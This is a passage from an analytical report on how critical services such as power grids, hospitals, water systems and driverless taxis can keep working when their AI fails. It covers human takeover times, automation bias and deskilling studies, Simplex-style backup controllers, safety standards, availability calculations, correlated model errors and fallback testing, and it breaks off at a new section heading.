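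Operators can make the serious counterargument that AI also prevents failures. Entergy Louisiana, an electric utility, uses smart meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing, so crews can replace them beforehand. The system also helps to reroute power and isolate faults. Stewart and colleagues report that it has prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about 90 minutes per outage.

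Those are the most concrete results available, but they come second-hand from a trade publication. The count of avoided outages depends on assumptions about which transformers would have failed and when. Utilities can also reroute power automatically without AI. A comparison with similar districts that used only conventional automation would show how much the AI contributed.

Other benefits are still mostly expectations. Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, hopes AI will shorten its studies of new power stations by up to 80%. The studies take 18 to 27 months, so an 80% cut would reduce them to about four to five months. Applicants can still choose the conventional process, which gives the operator a fallback and a way to check the AI's results. California's grid operator is testing an assistant that reads outage reports and summarises how the outages are likely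 to affect the grid, but Stewart and colleagues give no measured improvement. ERCOT is developing a tool to find errors in its market data. Under the old rules-based method, some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Early results suggest the new tool works faster, though ERCOT does not say by how much.

If the Entergy figures are roughly right, refusing to use AI would also make customers' power somewhat less reliable. But the benefit lasts only while the AI works or the utility has another way to find failing transformers. If Entergy stopped its other checks and then lost the AI, worn transformers would stay in service, and Entergy might not discover them until they caused a power cut.

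## Can people take over in time?

Override rules assume that when an AI fails, somebody can step in before it causes harm. That person has to notice the fault, understand the situation, decide what to do and then do it. Override works only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(available),

where t(available) runs from the start of the fault to the moment when it is too late to prevent harm. The clock starts with the fault, not the alarm, so an hour in which nobody notices anything counts in full.

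### Fast and slow takeovers

When a power line short-circuits, protection equipment usually has to disconnect it within about a tenth of a second. A person needs about twice that long just to react to a light they are expecting. If AI controlled the protection and failed, only another automatic device could take over in time. People could still set limits on the AI beforehand, or reconnect a line it disconnected by mistake.

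People have much more time to correct a maintenance plan. Suppose an AI leaves a worn pump out of the plan, and the pump will fail in 30 days. An engineer who reviews the plan every week should notice within seven days. If inspecting the pump and choosing a repair then takes three days, and getting and fitting the part takes five, there are still 15 days left.

The hospital whose deterioration alert went silent overnight falls in between. Its last step was to score each ward by hand.

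| | Short circuit | Silent ward alert | Pump missing from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.2 seconds | 20 minutes | 7 days |
| Understand and decide | Several seconds | 10 minutes | 3 days |
| Act | Several seconds | 35 minutes | 5 days |
| Time available | 0.1 seconds | Perhaps an hour | 30 days |

The nurses need 65 minutes to cover the whole ward, which is too slow for a patient who deteriorates within the hour, so they start with the patients who had the highest scores. Operators should also plan for a slow takeover, such as one on an understaffed night shift, because if the average takeover only just meets the time limit, many will miss it.

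### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

Even experienced doctors may follow an AI's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who used AI. In one experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

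When the suggestions were correct, the radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly, regardless of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% correctly and very experienced ones 45.5%. The experiment probably overstates the danger in practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products and the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients.

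People can also rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing. In another study in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Being able to override the AI helps little in such cases, because it has made no suggestion for the reader to reject.

Training does not fully solve the problem. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and this group reasoned significantly less accurately than the other half. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

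Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the recommendations for three cases contained serious errors. Physicians who also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the rating averaged the output of three other language models, so it could fail in the same outage as the AI it was checking.

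### Do people lose the skill to take over?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. Doctors at four centres had started using AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, but still did some procedures without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

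The study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to AI, so the patients examined without it may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London similarly warned, through Science Media Centre Spain, that factors other than AI might have influenced the result.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the doctors' combined detection rate runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though a change in the mix of patients remains possible. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist objected that his own rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. That is a fair point about individuals, since the 19 doctors averaged only about 42 unassisted procedures each before the AI arrived, and with so few, a doctor's rate would typically vary by about seven points by chance.

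*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured skill by counting the procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
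|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The result is less certain for the inexperienced doctors, because some did few procedures in the last phase and the experience they all gained during the study could have hidden a loss of skill.

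Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the first hours of an outage are the most dangerous, because staff have had no time to readjust to working without AI.

### When 1,500 cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but sent so many requests that a backlog developed, leaving cars waiting in the road.

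More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled for at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counted at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve in person. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at a substation.

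Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the following February the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles. That can be plenty when cars need help one at a time. If 1,500 cars in one city requested help at once and each request took 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), 70 agents would need almost 11 minutes to answer them all, even if they ignored every other city. Answering them all within two minutes would take 375 agents.

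City supervisors were concerned that some agents work in the Philippines. The distance delays a message by about a tenth of a second, which would matter for steering a car remotely but hardly explains a wait of several minutes. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the company lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

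Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars make for human help. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars no longer need to ask at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should work better than hiring hundreds of people to wait for the next power cut. However, an earthquake could confuse the cars in ways the instructions do not cover, and Waymo would again need to have enough people to respond or decide early to stop the cars.

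Outsiders cannot check whether staffing is sufficient. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote workers step in, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

### When overriding the AI makes things worse

A person who takes over in time may still make a worse decision than the AI would have. Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), it found that adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better than people and raised it where the AI was not.

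*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured how overriding an AI affects accuracy in lie detection. Participants would have been right about 89% of the time if they had accepted every AI verdict, but they reversed some and did worse, even when they could see the model's accuracy and confidence. Lie detection is a favourable test for AI because people are so bad at it, but Goh and colleagues found a similar result in a trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

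These results count against letting staff replace a working AI's answer whenever they disagree with it. They support allowing an override only when a person has evidence that the AI lacks. Research on courts also supports this rule. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a group of judges who outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Adding details from the case reports, such as homelessness, helped researchers predict these judges' decisions, which suggests that the judges were using such information well. Under this rule, a water engineer could override the AI because she knows that a pressure sensor is broken, but not merely because the AI's answer surprises her.

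Where there is time, a second person can settle disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a method in which a person and an AI decide independently, and another person breaks the tie if they differ. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q and their errors are independent, the final decision is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

Suppose an AI and a person independently answer the same yes-or-no question, and a second person decides when they disagree. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each person is right 80% of the time, the final answer is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than the AI alone. About a quarter of cases would need the second person. If each person is right only 60% of the time, the final answer is right 79.2% of the time, and the operator would do better to accept the AI's answer. With this AI, human review improves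 accuracy only if each person is right more than 75% of the time.

But these comparisons all assume that the AI is working normally. Staff should always be able to stop a system that shows signs of a fault, as the EU's AI Act also requires for high-risk systems. They may need stronger grounds to replace its answer with their own while it is working normally.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

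Regular work without AI is the most direct way to preserve skill, but the colonoscopy studies did not test a schedule for it. Doctors can also miss more growths without AI. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, so 100 procedures without it might leave about 14 more people with undetected growths, most of them small. In Norway, AI made no clear difference to experienced doctors. Practice without AI therefore poses the least risk to patients when experienced doctors do it, and a hospital would also rely on these doctors in an outage.

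Timing each step of a drill can show whether people are able to take over fast enough. Some drills should start without warning, because staff who expect a fault tend to notice it sooner. The evidence for drills comes mostly from practical experience rather than controlled trials of AI failures.

Simulators let staff practise on faults that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant. American reactor operators already take regular simulator tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training for human overseers include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. That is sensible given the ChatGPT trial, in which a general course left doctors vulnerable to AI errors, but the trial did not test whether practice with errors works better.

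Recording the reasons for overrides would help an operator learn which ones were justified. Sánchez supports a proposal that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. If only rejections required a reason, a busy doctor could avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding should not harm anyone's career, for example by lowering their score for cases completed per hour. In an emergency, the explanation has to wait until afterwards. Sánchez also proposes tracking how often staff override AI as a safety indicator, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that this works.

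Minimum staffing is the most straightforward requirement to calculate, as long as the operator plans for many simultaneous failures. A California law gave driverless-car companies until 1 July 2026 to let emergency services reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. That would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes. But the law doesn't limit how long a stalled car can wait for help, and Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

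### A reserve of critical workers

In November 2026, the American research organisation RAND proposed a reserve of people who could keep vital services running if AI failed or proved less reliable than promised. It would include funded training places, incentives for experienced workers to stay, written procedures, and a pool of people who regularly recertify and take part in drills. Governments would choose which occupations to cover using CISA's list of 55 national critical functions, which depend on people such as grid dispatchers and water-treatment operators.

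RAND's main precedent is COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to bring COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep paying unemployment benefits. RAND also warns that much expertise is never written down. Nuclear scientists who tried to restart production of some weapons materials could not reproduce a component from the 1970s and 1980s without substantial investment.

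A reserve would be too slow for many failures. Retired call-takers could not reach an emergency centre in the first minutes of a storm, and no reservist could have cleared Waymo's queue in time. A reserve would be more useful in a cyberattack that disables hospital systems for weeks, or after a supplier withdraws a product. Even then, reservists would need recent practice on the equipment at the site where they would work.

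The obvious objection is the cost of paying people to maintain skills they may never use. RAND concedes that redundancy is inherently inefficient but compares the reserve to backup generators and strategic stockpiles, which also look wasteful until an emergency. It argues that governments must coordinate the reserve because markets are better at cutting costs than at preserving spare capacity. The comparison with generators is reasonable, but RAND does not estimate what a reserve would cost or how much downtime it would prevent. It suggests states start with pilot programmes, which could provide these figures if they recorded how quickly reservists took over and how well they did the work.

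## How is a system built to keep working without its AI?

When an AI system fails faster than people can react, the fallback has to start automatically. Engineers add simpler equipment around the AI that can limit its commands, replace it or shut the process down. These designs suit physical processes with measurable limits, such as the maximum pressure in a water main. They offer much less protection for judgements, such as how urgent an emergency call is, because no instrument can measure whether the AI's answer was right.

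### Handing over to a simpler controller

The most established design is the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance. Runtime assurance means checking a system's safety while it runs, because engineers cannot prove beforehand that it will always be safe. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a Simplex system has a complex primary controller (such as a neural network), a verified backup controller, a monitor and a switch. At regular intervals, the monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the process safe if the AI stayed in control until the next check. If not, the backup takes over.

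*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can take over from there and keep the process within its limits. A state can be within the limits but not recoverable. For example, if a pipe has a limit of 10 bar and the pressure is at 9.9 bar and climbing quickly, no controller can slow the pumps in time. A common rule is therefore to switch to the backup before the process reaches the edge of the recoverable region, with a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

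For a quantity *x* that must stay below a limit *L*, the backup takes over when

x > L − vT − vΔt,

where *v* is the fastest that *x* can rise, *T* is the time the backup needs to stop the rise, and Δt is the time between checks.

Suppose an AI controls the pumps on a main that could burst above 10 bar. The pressure can rise by at most 0.3 bar a second, the backup needs two seconds to stop the rise, and the monitor checks once a second (illustrative figures). The highest recoverable pressure is 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4 bar. Because the pressure can rise another 0.3 bar between checks, the switching point is 9.4 − 0.3 × 1 = 9.1 bar. If a check reads 9.05 bar, the AI keeps control. In the worst case, the pressure reaches 9.35 bar by the next check, the backup takes over, and the pressure peaks at 9.95 bar.

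If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 bar, the switching point has to drop to 9.0 bar. Slower checks lower it much further. With a check every five seconds, the backup would have to take over at 7.9 bar even with a perfect sensor, and the AI would lose much of its useful range. The company would need a similar rule for low pressure.

The backup can do less than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup needs only a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety. At a water company, for example, the AI might minimise the electricity bill, while the backup runs the pumps at fixed speeds. The company would pay more for power during an AI failure, but its customers would still have water.

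An alternative is shielding, which leaves the AI in control but rejects or changes any command that would take the process out of the safe region. Shielding avoids a sudden handover. However, ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, warns that if the limits are too tight, the AI ends up imitating the limiter and the operator gains nothing from the AI. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

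Some good backup controllers are also too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. If a check takes too long, the system follows a stored plan it has already found to be safe. In a case study of F-16 aircraft, the method provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks steering the aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands.

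Traditionally, the backup then stayed in control for good, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which added a way to retrain the AI and return control to it. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the AI gets control back only once the system is safe and stable. The return point should be well below the switching point. If both were 9.1 bar, control could pass back and forth every second. The water company might instead wait until the pressure had stayed below 8.5 bar for ten minutes.

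### Where the monitor can fail

The protection depends on the numbers engineers give the monitor. If a valve slammed shut and the pressure rose by 0.5 bar a second instead of 0.3, the main in the example could reach 10.6 bar before the backup stopped the rise. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules calculated in advance are only as reliable as the safety calculations behind them, and that restrictive calculations make the rules too cautious. Too much caution can also become dangerous if staff tire of needless handovers and widen the limits.

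Sensors are another weak point. A pressure gauge stuck at 8 bar would mislead both the AI and the monitor, so the monitor needs its own gauge or a test for readings that never change.

Monitoring is much harder when no single measurement shows danger. A program that checks brain scans for bleeds has no equivalent of the 10-bar limit, so its monitor has to look for unusual inputs or low confidence. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The program could report with high confidence that an image from an unfamiliar scanner shows no bleed, and the monitor would let the result through. A second AI could act as the monitor, but then the developer has to justify treating the two as independent.

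The monitor can also stop working. A sensible design lets the AI keep control only while the monitor sends a regular signal, so that the backup takes over if the signal stops.

### Keeping the safety system separate

Many industrial sites also have a safety instrumented system, which acts only when a measurement crosses a limit. In an example from ISA SafeSec (2024), an industry event, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, a safety controller applies a fixed rule, and a valve shuts. If this equipment is separate from the AI, a fault in the AI cannot disable it. Shutting the valve also stops the process, so the safety system protects people but does not keep the service running. A water company would still need a backup controller to keep supplying water.

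*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI tool designed to work alongside a conventional emergency shutdown system while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings, then forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. This gives operators time to act before the hydrogen reaches about 4% of the air, the lowest concentration at which it can burn. If it reaches that level, the shutdown system closes the valves and stops the pumps, whatever the AI has predicted.

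Without the AI, the system would therefore lose its early warning but not its shutdown function. However, both functions use the same sensor readings, so a bad sensor could affect both. Flehmig and colleagues also tested the forecasts on data from an experimental channel, not a ship.

A one-way link can separate the AI further. The usual device, a data diode, has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back. An AI in a distant data centre could use the plant's readings to predict pump failures, but neither a faulty model nor a hacker could send a command through the link. CISA and its partners favour this kind of arrangement in their joint guidance. However, staff have to enter any recommended change by hand, which is acceptable for a maintenance plan but too slow for continuous control. The transmitter also gets no confirmation that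 data arrived, so the receiving side has to check for gaps.

### What do the safety standards allow?

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For railways, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the SIL 4 limit as between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for each function, or one failure in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years of operation. Developers of AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a model that made one decision a second with 99% accuracy would make 36 errors an hour. The railway would have to show that practically none of these errors could cause an accident.

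The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. In 2022, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, found no usable information on AI in it. TR 5469 partly fills this gap by classifying AI by usage level, from A1 to D, and by technology class. The usage level describes how the AI relates to the safety function, and the technology class describes how well engineers can verify the AI.

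| Role of the AI | Class I: existing standards are enough | Class II: extra methods can fill the gaps | Class III: no adequate method known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the safety system (A1, A2) | Apply existing standards | Add further requirements | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| Used to develop the safety system (B1, B2) | Apply existing standards | Add further requirements | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
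| Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly (C) | Apply existing standards | Add further requirements | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| Separate, with no effect on the safety function (D) | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

Deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III, which gives developers a strong reason to aim for level D. Flehmig and colleagues classify their hydrogen tool as level D. But TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the hydrogen tool is meant to reduce emergency shutdowns. If operators came to rely on its warnings, a failure of the AI would make shutdowns more frequent. Level C therefore seems at least as accurate, and it would require more evidence about the AI.

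TR 5469 is only informative, but the third edition of IEC 61508 will use its classes. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The draft text published by BSI, the British standards body, covers class I software. It covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, and it does not cover class III.

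A company that wanted a neural network to trigger an emergency shutdown would depend on TS 22440, which was still in development in October. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until TS 22440 is ready, a conventional shutdown system with the AI kept outside it is much easier to justify.

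### A ladder from full AI to manual work

A service can have several fallbacks, each simpler than the one before. The table shows how a water company might run its pumps this way, though the thresholds are only illustrative.

| Level | How the pumps run | When to move down | What the company loses by being here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI | A cloud model plans from weather, prices and demand | No valid plan arrives for five minutes | Nothing |
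| Small local model | An on-site model forecasts demand from the company's own sensors | Forecasts are more than 10% wrong for an hour | Some energy savings |
| Fixed rules | A pump starts when the tank is 40% full and stops at 80% | Tank readings are missing or contradictory | The ability to plan ahead |
| Manual work | Staff read gauges and operate the pumps | Staff can no longer keep up | Staff time and speed |

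The company should sometimes skip levels. A broken tank sensor disables the fixed rules and probably the local model too, so staff may have to take over at once. Each level also needs its own route to the pumps. If the local model checks its licence over the internet, for example, an internet outage can disable it along with the cloud model.

Switching between levels is itself a risk, because two controllers might send conflicting commands, or neither might be in charge. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes certifying such switches between cloud and local control as an unsolved problem. The established safety standards were not written for control that depends on a distant data centre. An operator can reduce the risk by letting only one controller command the pumps at a time and making each command expire after a short time.

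### How much uptime does a second AI service add?

If a service needs every part in a chain, its availability is the product of the availabilities of the parts:

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ.

Assume that power is available 99.99% of the time, the network 99.95%, the cloud 99.99% and the AI model service 99.5%. The last figure is close to what Anthropic reported for its API in the summer of 2026. The chain's availability is

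0.9999 × 0.9995 × 0.9999 × 0.995 = 0.9943,

or 99.43%, which means about 50 hours of downtime a year. The model service causes most of it.

Now add a second model service that can take over immediately. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are down is the product of their unavailabilities, where U = 1 − A:

U(pair) = 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025.

The two model services would be down at the same time for only 13 minutes a year. The whole chain would be down for about 6.35 hours a year, nearly all because of the power, network and cloud that both services share. A third model service would save at most those 13 minutes, so the next improvement should be a second network connection.

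Real services may not fail independently. Engineers often allow for this with a factor β, the share of failures that affect both:

U(pair) = βU + ((1 − β)U)².

If β is 10%, this gives 0.0005 + 0.0045² = 0.00052, and the chain's downtime rises to about 10.7 hours a year. The 10% is an assumption, and operators have little evidence for choosing a better figure. ChatGPT's outage and Claude's partial outage on 3 September 2026 overlapped for about 34 minutes, more than the 13 minutes expected in a whole year if failures were independent, but one overlap is not enough to estimate β.

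A modest model on the company's own equipment could help more than a second cloud service, because it needs neither the network nor the cloud. The network, cloud and model service together are unavailable 0.0056 of the time. If the local model works only 99% of the time, it would be down during such an outage 0.0056 × 0.01 = 0.000056 of the time. Adding the power failures brings total downtime to about 1.4 hours a year.

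This assumes that the switch to the local model always works. If it fails with probability *s*, the unavailability before power failures is

U = U(cloud chain) × [s + (1 − s) × U(local)].

With a switch that fails once in 20 attempts, the downtime rises to about 3.8 hours.

| Design | Downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One cloud model service | 49.9 hours |
| Two services, 10% of failures shared | 10.7 hours |
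| Two independent services | 6.35 hours |
| One service and a local model; the switch fails once in 20 times | 3.8 hours |
| One service and a local model; the switch always works | 1.4 hours |

The table counts the service as available whenever any model is running, even if its answers are worse.

### Can a second model catch wrong answers?

A second model adds less protection against errors than against outages, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did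 more accurate models, even from different companies. An operator that buys the two best models may therefore get less protection against errors than it expects, even if they come from different companies.

Comparing two models' answers can miss many more errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong in 5% of cases, and staff investigate whenever the two disagree. If the errors were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong answers, both models would give the same wrong answer in about 0.08% of cases. Suppose instead that half of each model's errors fell on cases the other also got wrong, and that they chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Then 1.5% of all cases would pass the check with a wrong answer, about 18 times as many.

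Adding more models does not eliminate failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. Voting can still help with the other problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

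Programs can also seem more varied than they are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined AI-written programs that failed in different ways and found that many had the same underlying fault.

Some pairs of models do seem to make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks. For eight of them, the sizes of the errors were strongly correlated across tasks (0.90 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Between Claude and Gemini, the two most accurate, the correlation was only 0.12. That conflicts with the pattern Kim and colleagues found, so an operator cannot assume that a pair is either independent or redundant. The operator has to test the pair on its own work and repeat the test after each update. One suitable measure, from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity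 Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), is how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong.

Asking the same model again is cheaper but has similar limits. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four questions in a group. The questions are based on ones that some model had already failed, so these scores probably exaggerate the error rate in everyday work. They still show that a successful demonstration is weak evidence that a model will handle the next similar case.

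Asking a model the same question several times exposes an error only if its answer changes. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered 226 questions about satellite images three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. Repeating the questions would have exposed the errors on the 13, but it could have missed many of the 20 if the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

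A check on an AI's output is stronger when it uses different evidence from the AI. A water company can compare an AI's demand forecast with the flow through its meters, and a simple calculation can show that a pump plan would empty a tank by morning. Many emergency calls and scans can't be checked by such a calculation, so a person with additional information remains the better check.

### How to test a fallback

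In the downtime example, a switch that failed once in 20 attempts nearly tripled the downtime, so its reliability is worth measuring. A few successful tests are not enough, because after a switch works *n* times in a row, the operator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row, which is more than a year of weekly tests. Operators can automate most of these tests on a copy of the system and run a smaller number on the real equipment to confirm that the copy behaves the same way.

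Fault injection means creating a fault deliberately to see how the system responds. For the pressure controller, the tests might include these:

| Fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Cut the AI's connection | The next level takes over before the last command expires |
| Freeze a pressure reading | The monitor rejects it and uses the second gauge |
| Delay the AI's commands by ten seconds | The pumps ignore the old commands |
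| Send a command that would raise the pressure too far | The backup takes over at the switching point |
| Stop the monitor | The backup takes over |

TR 5469 also suggests altering individual weights, the numbers a neural network has learned, to imitate hardware faults. It cites research that found neural networks fairly resistant to small errors of this kind, so the faults in the table are probably a better place to start.

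A planned disconnection tests the whole service, including the staff. The operator first cuts the real link to the AI at a quiet time, with extra people present and a rule for ending the test, then repeats the test during a busy period. The test should also cut off supporting services such as remote sign-in, because a real outage may disable them too. Some tests should last a day or more, because a local model might work well for an hour and then stop when its login expires or its weather data go out of date.

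Bringing the AI back can cause a second failure. A cautious restoration would go as follows:

1. Keep the fallback in control until staff know that the cause of the failure has gone.
2. Confirm that the AI is the version the operator tested. If the supplier changed or retrained it during the repair, test the changed parts and anything they affect again.
3. Give the AI the data it missed, so that it does not plan from yesterday's tank levels.
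4. Run it without control and compare its commands with what the fallback is doing, ideally through a full daily cycle of demand.
5. Return control to one pumping station at a moment when the AI and the fallback would send nearly the same command, so that the pressure does not jump.
6. Add the other stations gradually, with the fallback ready to take over again.

The gradual return also limits the load on the AI service. If every pumping station reconnected at once and requested a new plan, the requests could create a backlog like the one that prolonged the Amazon outage of October 2025, and the water company could lose the AI again.

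## When must the AI run on the operator's own premises?

The law rarely requires an operator to run AI on its own equipment. The security standards for the American high-voltage grid come closest, though they never mention the cloud. Most other hosting rules concern who can see the data or which government has power over the supplier, and an operator can often comply while using AI in someone else's data centre. These rules usually let the operator decide whether the AI must keep working if its network connection fails.

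### Four demands behind the word "local"

Suppliers and politicians use "local" and "sovereign" for four separate demands:

- **Data location.** The data stay in a particular country or building.
- **Governing law.** No foreign government can order the supplier to hand over data or end the service.
- **Control over changes.** Only the operator can update, alter or stop the system.
- **Disconnected operation.** The system keeps working with no link to the internet or the vendor.

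A product can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt keeps data in Germany, but under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 American authorities can require the company to hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored.

Equipment on the operator's own site can also depend on the vendor. Suppose a hospital buys a server and installs it on site to check brain scans for bleeds. The scans never leave the building, and the vendor is a domestic company, so no foreign law applies. But the server must contact the vendor at noon each day to renew its licence. If a digger cuts the hospital's internet cable at 6 pm on Friday, the AI stops at noon on Saturday, even though the server still works. The vendor could also stop the AI by refusing to renew the licence during a billing dispute, or change it by sending an update.

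Microsoft's Azure Local runs on the customer's hardware but normally has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it goes longer without contact, existing virtual machines keep running, but the customer cannot create new ones. Amazon warns in its documentation that Outposts, a comparable product, is not designed for disconnected operation. Microsoft and Google also sell products for sites with no outside connection. A buyer therefore needs to ask how long a product runs offline and which functions stop first, then disconnect it to check the answers.

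### When suppliers cut off a customer

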